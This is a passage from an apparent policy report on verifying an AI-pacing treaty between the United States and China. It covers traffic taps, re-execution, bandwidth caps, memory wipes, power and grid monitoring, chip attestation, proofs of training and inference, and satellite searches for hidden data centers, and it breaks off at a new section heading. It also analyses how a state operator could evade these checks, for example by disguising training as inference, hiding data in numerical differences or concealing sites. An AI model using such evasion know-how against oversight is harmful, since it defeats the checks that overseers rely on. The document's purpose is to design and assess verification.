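Apart from the mathematics of hashing, both sides need to trust only things they can take apart and look at, such as glass, cables and walls. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea. Their "information barriers" measure the radiation from a warhead and show the inspectors only whether it passed. But according to the draft, arms control engineers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

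The Chinese cluster might still need American chips to re-execute a large model at a reasonable speed. The draft's solution is to give these chips the prompt but not the recorded answer, and to compare their output with that answer on a small Chinese-made device. A compromised chip then can't copy the recorded answer, so it has to do the computation to pass.

Re-execution also has to reproduce the answer exactly, which is difficult because chips round after each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a word in the answer. The operator therefore has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many prompts it processed together. Only the number of prompts changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes a single integer. Inspectors could instead tolerate small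 differences, but an operator could hide information in those differences.

When the answers don't match, the operator may have lied, but a cosmic ray or a software fault could also be the cause. The parties would need to agree beforehand how to investigate, and the draft doesn't specify a procedure. A missing record is easier to judge, because the operator promised to keep it.

The design suits inference better than training. A group of chips that serves customers exchanges little data with the rest of the data center, so one tap at the group's boundary can capture all the traffic that crosses it. During training, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so the tapped boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample traffic at a far higher rate than customer prompts require.

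### Telling training from inference without reading the code

Re-execution shows that a program turned certain inputs into certain outputs. Someone still has to decide whether that program was training a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes a tap of this kind, does not address that question. A Chinese cluster that could read the program might be able to tell, but the operator would be exposing its most valuable code to a rival's computer. The operator could also disguise the code. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any method that correctly decides what every possible program does, so inspectors would have to restrict which programs operators may run or accept false alarms.

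Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs only the size of the inputs and outputs and the amount of computation between them. The operator first freezes a copy of its model and code by handing over a hash. It must then be able to divide all its traffic into pairs of an input x and an output y, so that for every pair

size of x ≤ A, size of y ≤ B, and FLOP needed to get from x to y ≤ C

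where the computation may use nothing except x and the frozen copy.

Inference passes easily because a prompt of a million tokens, the word fragments that models read, takes up only about 2 megabytes. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens would take a million times as much input and far more computation than producing any answer. Splitting the training into steps as small as a prompt would not help an operator pass, because each step starts from the state left by the previous one. That state is not in the frozen copy, so it would have to count as input. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, it is around 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the million-token prompt.

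A cheater would need to shrink the data by a factor of millions, which leaves inspectors a lot of room for error. It is still unknown whether the limits would hold against training methods designed to get around them. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generate, and no choice of A, B and C would stop a monitored site from continuously producing such text, within its limits, for a much smaller hidden site that does the training.

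### Slow cables and empty memories

Parties could also make training physically difficult. Two networks connect the racks in an AI data center. The fast back-end network carries the updates that chips exchange during training, and the front-end network carries prompts and answers. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would remove the back-end network. This would achieve little by itself, because the front-end network may be only a few times slower, so inspectors would need to cap its speed as well. A rack that serves text probably needs only a few megabytes a second. At a cap of 10 megabytes a second, sending one update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes

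10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

In ordinary training, chips exchange such an update every few seconds.

Techniques for training across distant sites weaken this limit. Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections, with updates exchanged only every 30 steps and compressed 146-fold. If that worked equally well for a trillion parameters, and each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for 5 minutes and then spend 46 minutes sending its update. Training would be ten times slower, rather than thousands of times slower as the uncompressed figure suggests. But Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model, and its training connected about twenty copies of the model, while a large data center would have to connect thousands. The limit would also interfere with some legitimate uses, since models that produce video or watch a screen while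 they work need much more data than a chatbot.

Wiping the racks' memory regularly would make the cap more effective. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second can send or receive 864 gigabytes a day. If inspectors restored the rack to an approved state every day, it could not send even one uncompressed update between wipes.

The operator has to prove that the wipe was complete. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, tests a method in which inspectors send a short random seed, from which the rack computes enough numbers to fill its whole memory. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply. The firm measured that its processor could compute 40,900 hashes in that time, and it designed the calculation so that recreating a missing number takes at least 65,536 hashes. A rack that has kept something else in its memory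 therefore can't reply in time.

Amodo Design estimates, from tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower to wipe. Amodo's 1-terabyte test drive started at full speed but soon slowed, and took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, wiping the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours. This widely discussed figure is extrapolated from one drive, and writing to several drives at once might reduce it.

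Estimates also differ on how much data would survive a wipe. Flash drives hold spare capacity that a computer can't normally reach. By one reading of Amodo Design's component estimates, this adds up to more than 100 terabytes in a full rack, enough to store the training state of Kimi K3 at least five times. But Amodo Design expects to get the unwipeable part below 1 gigabyte with a minimal operating system. Keeping the disks outside the racks would avoid most of the problem, and the racks could reload approved model weights over the network after each wipe.

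### Watching the power supply

Taps and wipes both require altering the racks, but a power meter can stay outside the chips and doesn't read any code. During training, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange updates and start again, which gives their power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a detector based on this rhythm usually catches training hidden in declared inference within a day. The strongest concealment method avoided detection for a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. With that extra compute, a cheater with 10,000 H100s would need 56 days to get the benefit of 10^25 FLOP, giving inspectors almost twice as long to find the run by other means.

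*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses finer measurements of the current that feeds an H200 chip, and its published data include training hidden inside declared inference. The results are promising, but they depend on which methods of concealment the researchers thought to try. A programmer can make a chip's power use follow almost any curve by reordering the calculations. Power readings are therefore probably safer for deciding where to look than for clearing a site.

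### Security features inside the chip

A chip could report on its own work using two features that exist in AI chips today. Secure boot lets the chip start only software that carries an approved signature. Confidential computing encrypts the data the chip handles and produces a signed statement of which code it is running. The slowdown is modest. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper on proving what commercial AI services run, cites 2.9% for an H100 serving 64 requests at once and 15.4% for one serving a single request. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) suggests linking such statements from all of a data center's equipment with the center's cameras and door logs, so that outsiders could check the state of the whole building.

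Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification method. A more ambitious version adds a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this processor could count the FLOP a model has used, record hashes of the training data and prove that certain operations did not occur. Related proposals would have chips start a large training run only after every party to the agreement had approved the run with a cryptographic signature.

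All of these checks depend on who made the chip. A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's control of its secret key, so Chinese inspectors in an American data center would have to trust Nvidia, and American inspectors in China would have to trust Huawei. Publishing the design helps only if the factory follows it. Researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. The working draft on low-trust verification therefore recommends that researchers stop pursuing complex chips that two rivals would both trust, and this advice looks right for an agreement between the United States and China. Chip features make much more sense for American export controls or domestic law, where the inspecting government can oversee the manufacturer.

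### Proofs of training

An agreement that permits some training needs a way to check that the training run a developer declared is the one it carried out. Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer save the model's weights at intervals, along with the order in which it used the data. A verifier can then repeat a stretch of the training from one set of saved weights and check whether it produces the next. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit turned this into a scheme for inspecting rival developers, and most later work on verifying training builds on it. In Shavit's version, the chips themselves occasionally record the weights they hold. Inspectors collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a training history that accounts for each one.

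Shorter intervals between saved states let inspectors spot-check more parts of a run in the same time. If the developer of the 58-day run on 50,000 H100s saves a state every hour, repeating one interval on a sealed cluster of 1,000 H100s takes 50 hours. Repeating a single ten-second step takes only 500 seconds, so inspectors could check 300 random steps in under two days, which would give them a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of the steps. Saving the full state after all 500,000 steps would take at least 5 million terabytes of storage, but the developer could hand over a hash of each state, keep only the hourly states and rebuild the others when inspectors ask for them.

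A developer who wanted to cheat would try to fabricate a history that passes these spot checks, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved research problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates proofs of training as needing further research. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) go further and argue that no technical means of verifying training exists yet, so limits on training compute depend on developers' self-reports.

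### Zero-knowledge proofs

The sealed facility exists because a computer has to see the operator's secrets to check them. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for it. This is a piece of mathematics that convinces the inspectors that the operator knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

without revealing anything else about w. Here C is the public structure of the model, x the prompt, y the answer and w the weights.

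The usual objection to these proofs is how much compute they take. In one set of experiments in 2026, with very small models, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. But inspectors don't need a proof of everything. If proofs take a million times the compute of the original work, an operator that sets aside 0.1% of its compute for them can prove one token in every billion. If the inspectors choose which tokens to check after the operator has committed to all of them, a cheater can expect to get away with around a billion false tokens before one is checked. At a few bytes per token, the cheater could use them to smuggle a few gigabytes out of the racks, less than 1% of one update to a trillion-parameter model.

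This argument needed correcting. Each token depends on everything before it, so a proof that starts from scratch has to cover the whole conversation. With 10,000 tokens of context, checking one token then takes about 10,000 times more computation. The operator can avoid this by also committing to the intermediate results that the model stores for each token, so that a proof only has to cover a single step. But a false step can then hide information in those results as well as in the token. A large model stores around 30 kilobytes of them per token, so a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes. This is about ten thousand times larger than the original estimate of the leak, but it is still only enough for 30 full updates, and a training run normally takes many thousands.

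Developers have since reduced the computation each proof takes. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a proof system that keeps the model's weights secret. The paper lists compliance with AI pacing rules as one possible use. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the original computation, counting the context, for windows of 1,024 tokens. At 80 times, the same 0.1% of compute would prove one window in every 80,000. A cheater could expect to produce about 80 million false tokens, or some 160 megabytes, before being caught.

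FlashProve works on a model with a frontier architecture, the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, but it proves the computations of a version converted to whole-number arithmetic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that this version's top choice for the next token differs from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Operators would have to serve the converted model to customers or persuade inspectors to accept these differences, and operators could hide information in them. In the experiments with small models, about 0.3 bits per token could leak this way, roughly a tenth of the information a token carries.

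Solberg's own system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits models that are already public. Song's FlashProve-Next works with the original arithmetic and keeps the weights secret, but at its default settings it accepts an answer even if just under half of the computation behind it is wrong. That is enough to catch a company that quietly substitutes a cheaper model, but an inspectorate would want a much stricter setting. Song calculates that lowering the tolerance from a half to a tenth makes proofs require 6.6 times the resources.

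Reducing the compute needed for proofs of inference also solves only half of the inspectors' problem. Song explains that a proof shows that the operator has a correct record of the computation, but not which chips produced it or what else those chips did. Song also describes an attack in which the operator commits to a model that looks large but takes very little work to run. An operator could claim that such a model kept a whole data center busy while running it on a fraction of the chips. Inspectors would still need taps, wipes or power meters to show that the rest were not training something.

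Proofs of training are even less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times ranging from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, so proving time grew only about eightfold while model size grew about a hundredfold. But each proof covers 512 tokens, while a frontier training run uses trillions. Sampling would help here too, but no one has shown such proofs at the scale an agreement would regulate.

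### Pilots and readiness

Prototype equipment now exists for several of these checks. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo Design is building a pilot re-execution system with network taps on a rack of H200s. The system uses DiFR, a method that tolerates small differences between two runs of the same model and, according to Song, still detects a heavily compressed copy almost every time. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

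A working rack is still far from ready for use under a treaty. The working draft calls for equipment that parties could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the chips and ideally below 1%. But some of the parts it lists have not been built or demonstrated. According to the draft, no known commercial tap hashes traffic at full speed with such minimal logic, and nobody has yet built a fixed-circuitry filter to remove hidden signals from outgoing messages. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both chip features and external devices until research has advanced substantially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise places guarantee processors in its "requires R&D" category.

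| Method | Best measurement so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and re-execution | Pilot on one rack of H200s | Equipment that a rival state cannot subvert |
| Bandwidth caps | 28 hours to send one uncompressed update | Training methods that communicate little |
| Memory wipes | 43 minutes per tray without disks (estimate) | Disks and hidden spare capacity |
| Power meters | Most hidden runs caught within a day | Untried methods of concealment |
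| Chip security features | 2.9% to 15.4% slowdown on an H100 | Trust in the manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | 70 to 95 times the original computation | Whole-number versions of models |

Amodo Design looks to nuclear history for ways to close the gap. The US Project Vela, begun in 1959, funded much of the seismology that later made underground tests detectable. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists took instruments to the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, Soviet scientists took theirs to Nevada, and they measured a nuclear explosion at each site. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had never ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

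A joint experiment on AI could start with one rack in each country. Each side would tap the cable of the other's rack and look for a few planted violations. The experiment would cost far less than a nuclear test, and neither government would have to expose a frontier model. Its results would be harder to interpret than a nuclear test's, however, because a government that found a flaw in the other side's tap would have a strong incentive to let the experiment succeed and exploit the flaw later.

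## Finding undeclared data centers

Inspectors who check only declared sites will not find a data center that a party has left off its list. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, which belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors into its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the inspected facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was working on a nuclear weapon in other buildings there, and nobody detected the programme for a decade (Baute, *Timeline IRAQ*, 2004). Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts estimated that Iraq would need at least four or five years to produce enough material for a bomb, but according to Hirsch (2004), the programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected.

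In May 1991, after the Gulf War, a new inspection team in Iraq found bombed buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. Iraq had declared the plant at Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but the inspectors noticed that it had needed a huge supply of electricity and had far too many identical distribution cabinets for making transformers. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. The discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium by a method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Veterans of the Manhattan Project helped identify the method from the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

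Iraqi guards kept a second team out of the camp where Iraq had moved the magnets, and when the inspectors got in three days later, the equipment was gone. They then visited another camp unannounced. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving at the back. Colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. Iraq declared its enrichment programme on 7 July. Even in a country that had just lost a war, exposing the programme had required an odd electrical load, reconnaissance photographs, experts who recognised an old technology and a surprise visit.

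The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must tell the agency more about their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places. According to PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, inspectors may not check this information "mechanistically or systematically", but they may select locations to make sure no undeclared nuclear material is there. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, thinks Iraq could not have hidden most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had held such powers in time.

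But the protocol is voluntary. By September 2021, 132 states without nuclear weapons had ratified it, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Iran began applying it in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. An AI agreement would avoid this weakness if the main treaty gave inspectors access to undeclared places, though they would still need to know which places to visit.

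### The signs of a hidden data center

Anyone who builds a data center has to buy equipment, prepare a building, supply it with power and remove the heat. Each step leaves evidence, but the state that may be cheating holds some of it.

| Signal | How others can observe it | Does the host have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Satellite or aerial images | Not for satellites, but aircraft need permission to fly over |
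| Heat | Infrared satellite images | No |
| Power draw | Electricity meters and grid records | Yes, though images show substations and generators |
| Construction | Satellite images taken over months, building permits | Not for images, but permits are useful only if the host publishes them |
| Purchases of specialised parts | Suppliers' records, customs data | Not if the supplier is abroad and its government helps |
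| Noise and vibration | Sensors near the site | Usually |

In arms control treaties, "national technical means" are the tools a state can use without the other side's help, including satellites and signals interception. Interception is of little use against a data center because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the internal network.

**Cooling equipment** is the most useful sign of an AI data center. AI chips produce so much heat that the machinery for removing it usually extends outside the building. From above, it looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. AI data centers also tend to have a row of backup generators along the wall and a substation nearby. A warehouse of similar size has trucks and loading bays along its sides instead.

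**Heat** can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because the chips inside run around the clock. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin miner's data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, enough to make out cooling systems and substations. Bitcoin machines and AI chips both turn electricity into heat, so an image like this can show that a site is running but not whether it is being used for AI.

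**Power draw** is harder to disguise, but outsiders can rarely measure it. A utility can compare the electricity that enters a branch of its grid with the total on its customers' meters, and any difference beyond normal losses is unmetered use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, did this in the 2010s to find cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. By comparing readings from some 9,000 devices, BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s and their cooling.

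A data center with its own generators does not appear in the utility's records, but the generators may be visible. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, which had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines (Federation of American Scientists, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, 2026).

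**Construction** gives the earliest warning. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and satellites can follow the land clearing, foundations, steel frame and roof. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the building will hold. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. FAS found that the foundations were still unfinished in a satellite image taken 18 days earlier, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. If an agreement set a low limit on compute, inspectors would need to find a site during construction. They would have less warning if a cheater converted an existing building.

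**Purchases of specialised parts** can reveal a project before anyone knows where it is. Data centers need many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest searching suppliers' public statements and confidential records for buyers who have declared no site. But such records show only that someone bought a part. From May 2002, the IAEA reviewed every contract for exports to Iraq for items that a hidden nuclear programme might need. Baute writes that these reviews, even combined with data on Iraq's secret purchases, were far from enough to tell what was happening inside the country.

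### How Epoch AI surveys the world's data centers

Epoch AI's public catalogue shows how much outsiders can find without special powers. According to its *Methodology*, a search usually begins with company announcements, news reports, databases or social media posts, and satellite images come later. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

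The researchers used text to identify the county, and the images then helped them narrow the search to a building. FAS doubts that analysts can find large data centers from scratch with ordinary satellite images, because the buildings may look too generic. A covert project would issue no press releases, so inspectors would lack the clues that most of the catalogue depends on.

Once the researchers have found a site, they estimate its power from its cooling equipment. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and calculate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then

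power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

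Some estimates are less accurate. According to the manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of other available figures, such as those based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these same figures, so the comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. A more cautious analysis found that 80% of estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 10 megawatts probably uses between 7 and 14.

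Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. The researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a power of 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. A large AI site can also lack the most useful outward sign, visible cooling fans. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

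Power is also an increasingly poor guide to compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, a site with 10 megawatts of computing equipment would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. If satellites can find only sites above a certain number of megawatts, the compute a party can hide below that level will grow as chips become more efficient.

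On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten quoted a figure of 15% in July. This is rapid progress for a small research institute, but the catalogue is mostly American and is weakest for sites below 100 megawatts, where a covert project would most likely stay. Its coverage is also a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden site, because many of the listed sites were announced by their owners and most of the missing ones are missing only because nobody has catalogued them yet.

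### An image classifier that failed below ten megawatts

Nobody can examine every building in a large country by eye, so a search without prior clues would need software. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in the test sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

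Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so the result fits a true detection rate anywhere from zero to about 50%. The perfect score above 10 megawatts should also be treated with caution, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites were in the test. If there were 20, the true detection rate could be as low as 86%. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program may start to fail well below 10.

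They also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters just as much for a national search. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 5,900 buildings.

### What can be found at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten used the classifier's results and data on cooling and power to judge how detectable data centers of four sizes are. They first assumed that the owners make no attempt to hide the facilities.

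| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Can others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Not from its appearance |

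A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for its size. Of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. An array of cooling towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not need cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, which supermarkets and mid-size offices also use. A data center with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper pictures from aircraft would not help much, since they too show only the outside.

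How much these results matter depends on the agreement's compute ceiling. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors have months to look for sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites can detect most sites of that size. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a site with only 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a forbidden run in 29 days. Satellites alone would probably not find it in time, even if its owner made no effort to hide it.

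### How far electricity meters could extend the search

Koopmanschap and Barten think power records would add little at the smallest size. A steady load of 100 kilowatts, they argue, looks like that of any mid-size business with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, of which the United States has millions. Parshall disagrees. He looked at how steady the load is as well as how large, using the load factor:

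load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Most businesses close at night, so their load factor (average load divided by peak load) is around 0.5, while AI chips that train day and night have a load factor close to 1. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a model of the whole American building stock, almost no buildings exceeded that level. Parshall's evidence is stronger on this point because it comes from loads over time, while Koopmanschap and Barten rely on counts of buildings. But the measured buildings are not a representative sample, and they don't include places such as pumping stations.

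About 943,000 American commercial buildings have an average load above 25 kilowatts, roughly what 16 H100s need with cooling. If 0.8% of them had very steady loads, as in the measured sample, inspectors would have some 7,000 buildings to check. This would be a lot of work but not impossible, since OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

A cheater could instead put the chips behind the meter of a large factory, where their load would be a small part of the total. Parshall assumes that the factory must use at least five times as much power as the chips, since otherwise their load would be noticeable. A data center with about 20,000 H100s draws some 32 megawatts, and only around fifty industrial sites in the United States are big enough to hide that. They include refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and inspectors could visit all of them in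 a year. A data center with 2,048 chips would have fewer than a thousand possible hosts, and Parshall calculates that 329 random visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding it within two years.

Two years is too long for some agreements. At the speed assumed in the earlier tables, 2,048 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 141 days. By then, inspectors would have made only 127 visits. Parshall's figures imply about 700 possible hosts, so the inspectors would have had an 18% chance of finding the site. To reach 95% before the run ended, they would need about 1,700 visits a year. Parshall also assumes for this calculation that a visit always exposes the chips. If visits exposed them only half the time, even visiting every host once would give inspectors only a 50% chance of finding the site.

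The larger problem is that Parshall assumes the government trusts the readings from its own grid. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power. The assumption is reasonable if the US government wants to know whether an American company is hiding chips, or if the Chinese government suspects a Chinese one. It fails when either government checks the other, because a state that ran a covert project could also alter its utilities' records. Inspectors could install their own meters on the main lines of a rival's grid, but the readings would also show how much power military bases and weapons factories use.

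### When the host is hiding something

The estimates for satellites change once a party tries to conceal its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The number of chips without known owners also limits how large a hidden site could be.

This claim reflects how little anyone knows. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they have not studied concealment in depth, and that the 10,000 figure for unconcealed sites rests on a single analysis by Clymer. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than public researchers can, but legal, commercial or political obstacles may stop a search before technical limits do.

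The obvious places to hide a data center are underground, inside an ordinary industrial building and under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Power and cooling would be manageable. Once the site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat, except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but they would usually have to be inside the host's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the sound alone would be weak evidence of a data center.

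Building and repairing the site would be much more conspicuous. It would need pressure-resistant hulls, which only a limited number of known shipyards can make. It would also need a heavy power cable, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Satellites can track these ships even when their crews switch off the transponders. Large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians can fix most such faults quickly on land but not in a sealed capsule on the seabed.

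Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites unlikely. They think underground sites would be easier to maintain, and a disguised industrial building easier still, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention. Such sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but preparing them is less visible. For underground sites, inspectors could use sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors. The sensors must be close to the source, so they can help inspectors confirm a suspicion but not search a whole country.

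### Combining weak evidence

No single method reliably finds a well-hidden site, but several weak ones together might. Suppose a party has five sources of evidence, such as satellite images, thermal images, grid data, suppliers' records and informants, and each has a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site. If the sources are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, leaving an 83% chance that at least one exposes it.

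Silence is also informative. Let s be the probability the party gave to a hidden site before the search and m the probability that all the sources miss a site that exists. If the sources never raise false alarms, the suspicion that remains after they have all found nothing is

s × m ÷ (s × m + 1 − s)

If the party initially put the probability of its rival's guilt at 20%, that probability falls to 0.2 × 0.17 ÷ (0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8), or about 4%, which is much lower but does not prove innocence.

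The result depends heavily on whether the sources fail independently. A data center deep underground with its own generators would evade satellite images, thermal images and grid data at the same time. The table shows how the result changes if each source still has a 30% chance of detection on average, but the sources tend to fail together.

| How the five sources are related | Chance of finding the site | Suspicion left if all find nothing |
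|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 4% |
| Three of them always succeed or fail together | 66% | 8% |
| Half of hidden sites are well concealed (5% chance per source), half badly (55%) | 60% | 9% |
| All five always succeed or fail together | 30% | 15% |

The third case is probably the most realistic, because some cheaters are more careful than others. In that case, adding more sources of the same kind helps little. Going from five sources to ten would raise the chance of finding a site from 83% to 97% if the sources were independent, but only from 60% to 70% if half of the sites are well concealed, because nearly all the sites that the first five sources missed are the well-concealed ones. A party would gain more from a different kind of source, such as an engineer who has worked inside the building, than from another satellite.

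Sources also raise false alarms, so it matters whether they agree. Suppose each of the five independent sources has a 5% chance of reporting a hidden site that does not exist. If one source raises an alarm and the other four find nothing, a prior 20% probability that a hidden site exists rises only to 31%. If two raise alarms, it rises to 78%. The larger increase is justified only if the second source did not take its information or assumptions from the first.

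Iraq also shows how intelligence can mislead when inspectors are absent. After inspectors left in December 1998, foreign governments relied on satellite images, defectors' reports and evidence of attempted purchases. Baute writes that people took even the most pessimistic readings of this evidence at face value, and that national analysts may feel pressure to follow a single political line. Inspectors returned in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 they had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites, and the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He asked for more time, but the inspectors had to leave that month, before the American-led invasion. The Iraq Survey Group's later search did not contradict their findings.

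## Secret research and dispersed computing

Satellites, power records and suppliers' lists help inspectors find a large data center, but a covert project may not need one. It could use better algorithms to reduce the number of chips it requires, spread the chips over many small sites, or improve or copy a finished model instead of training a new one.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

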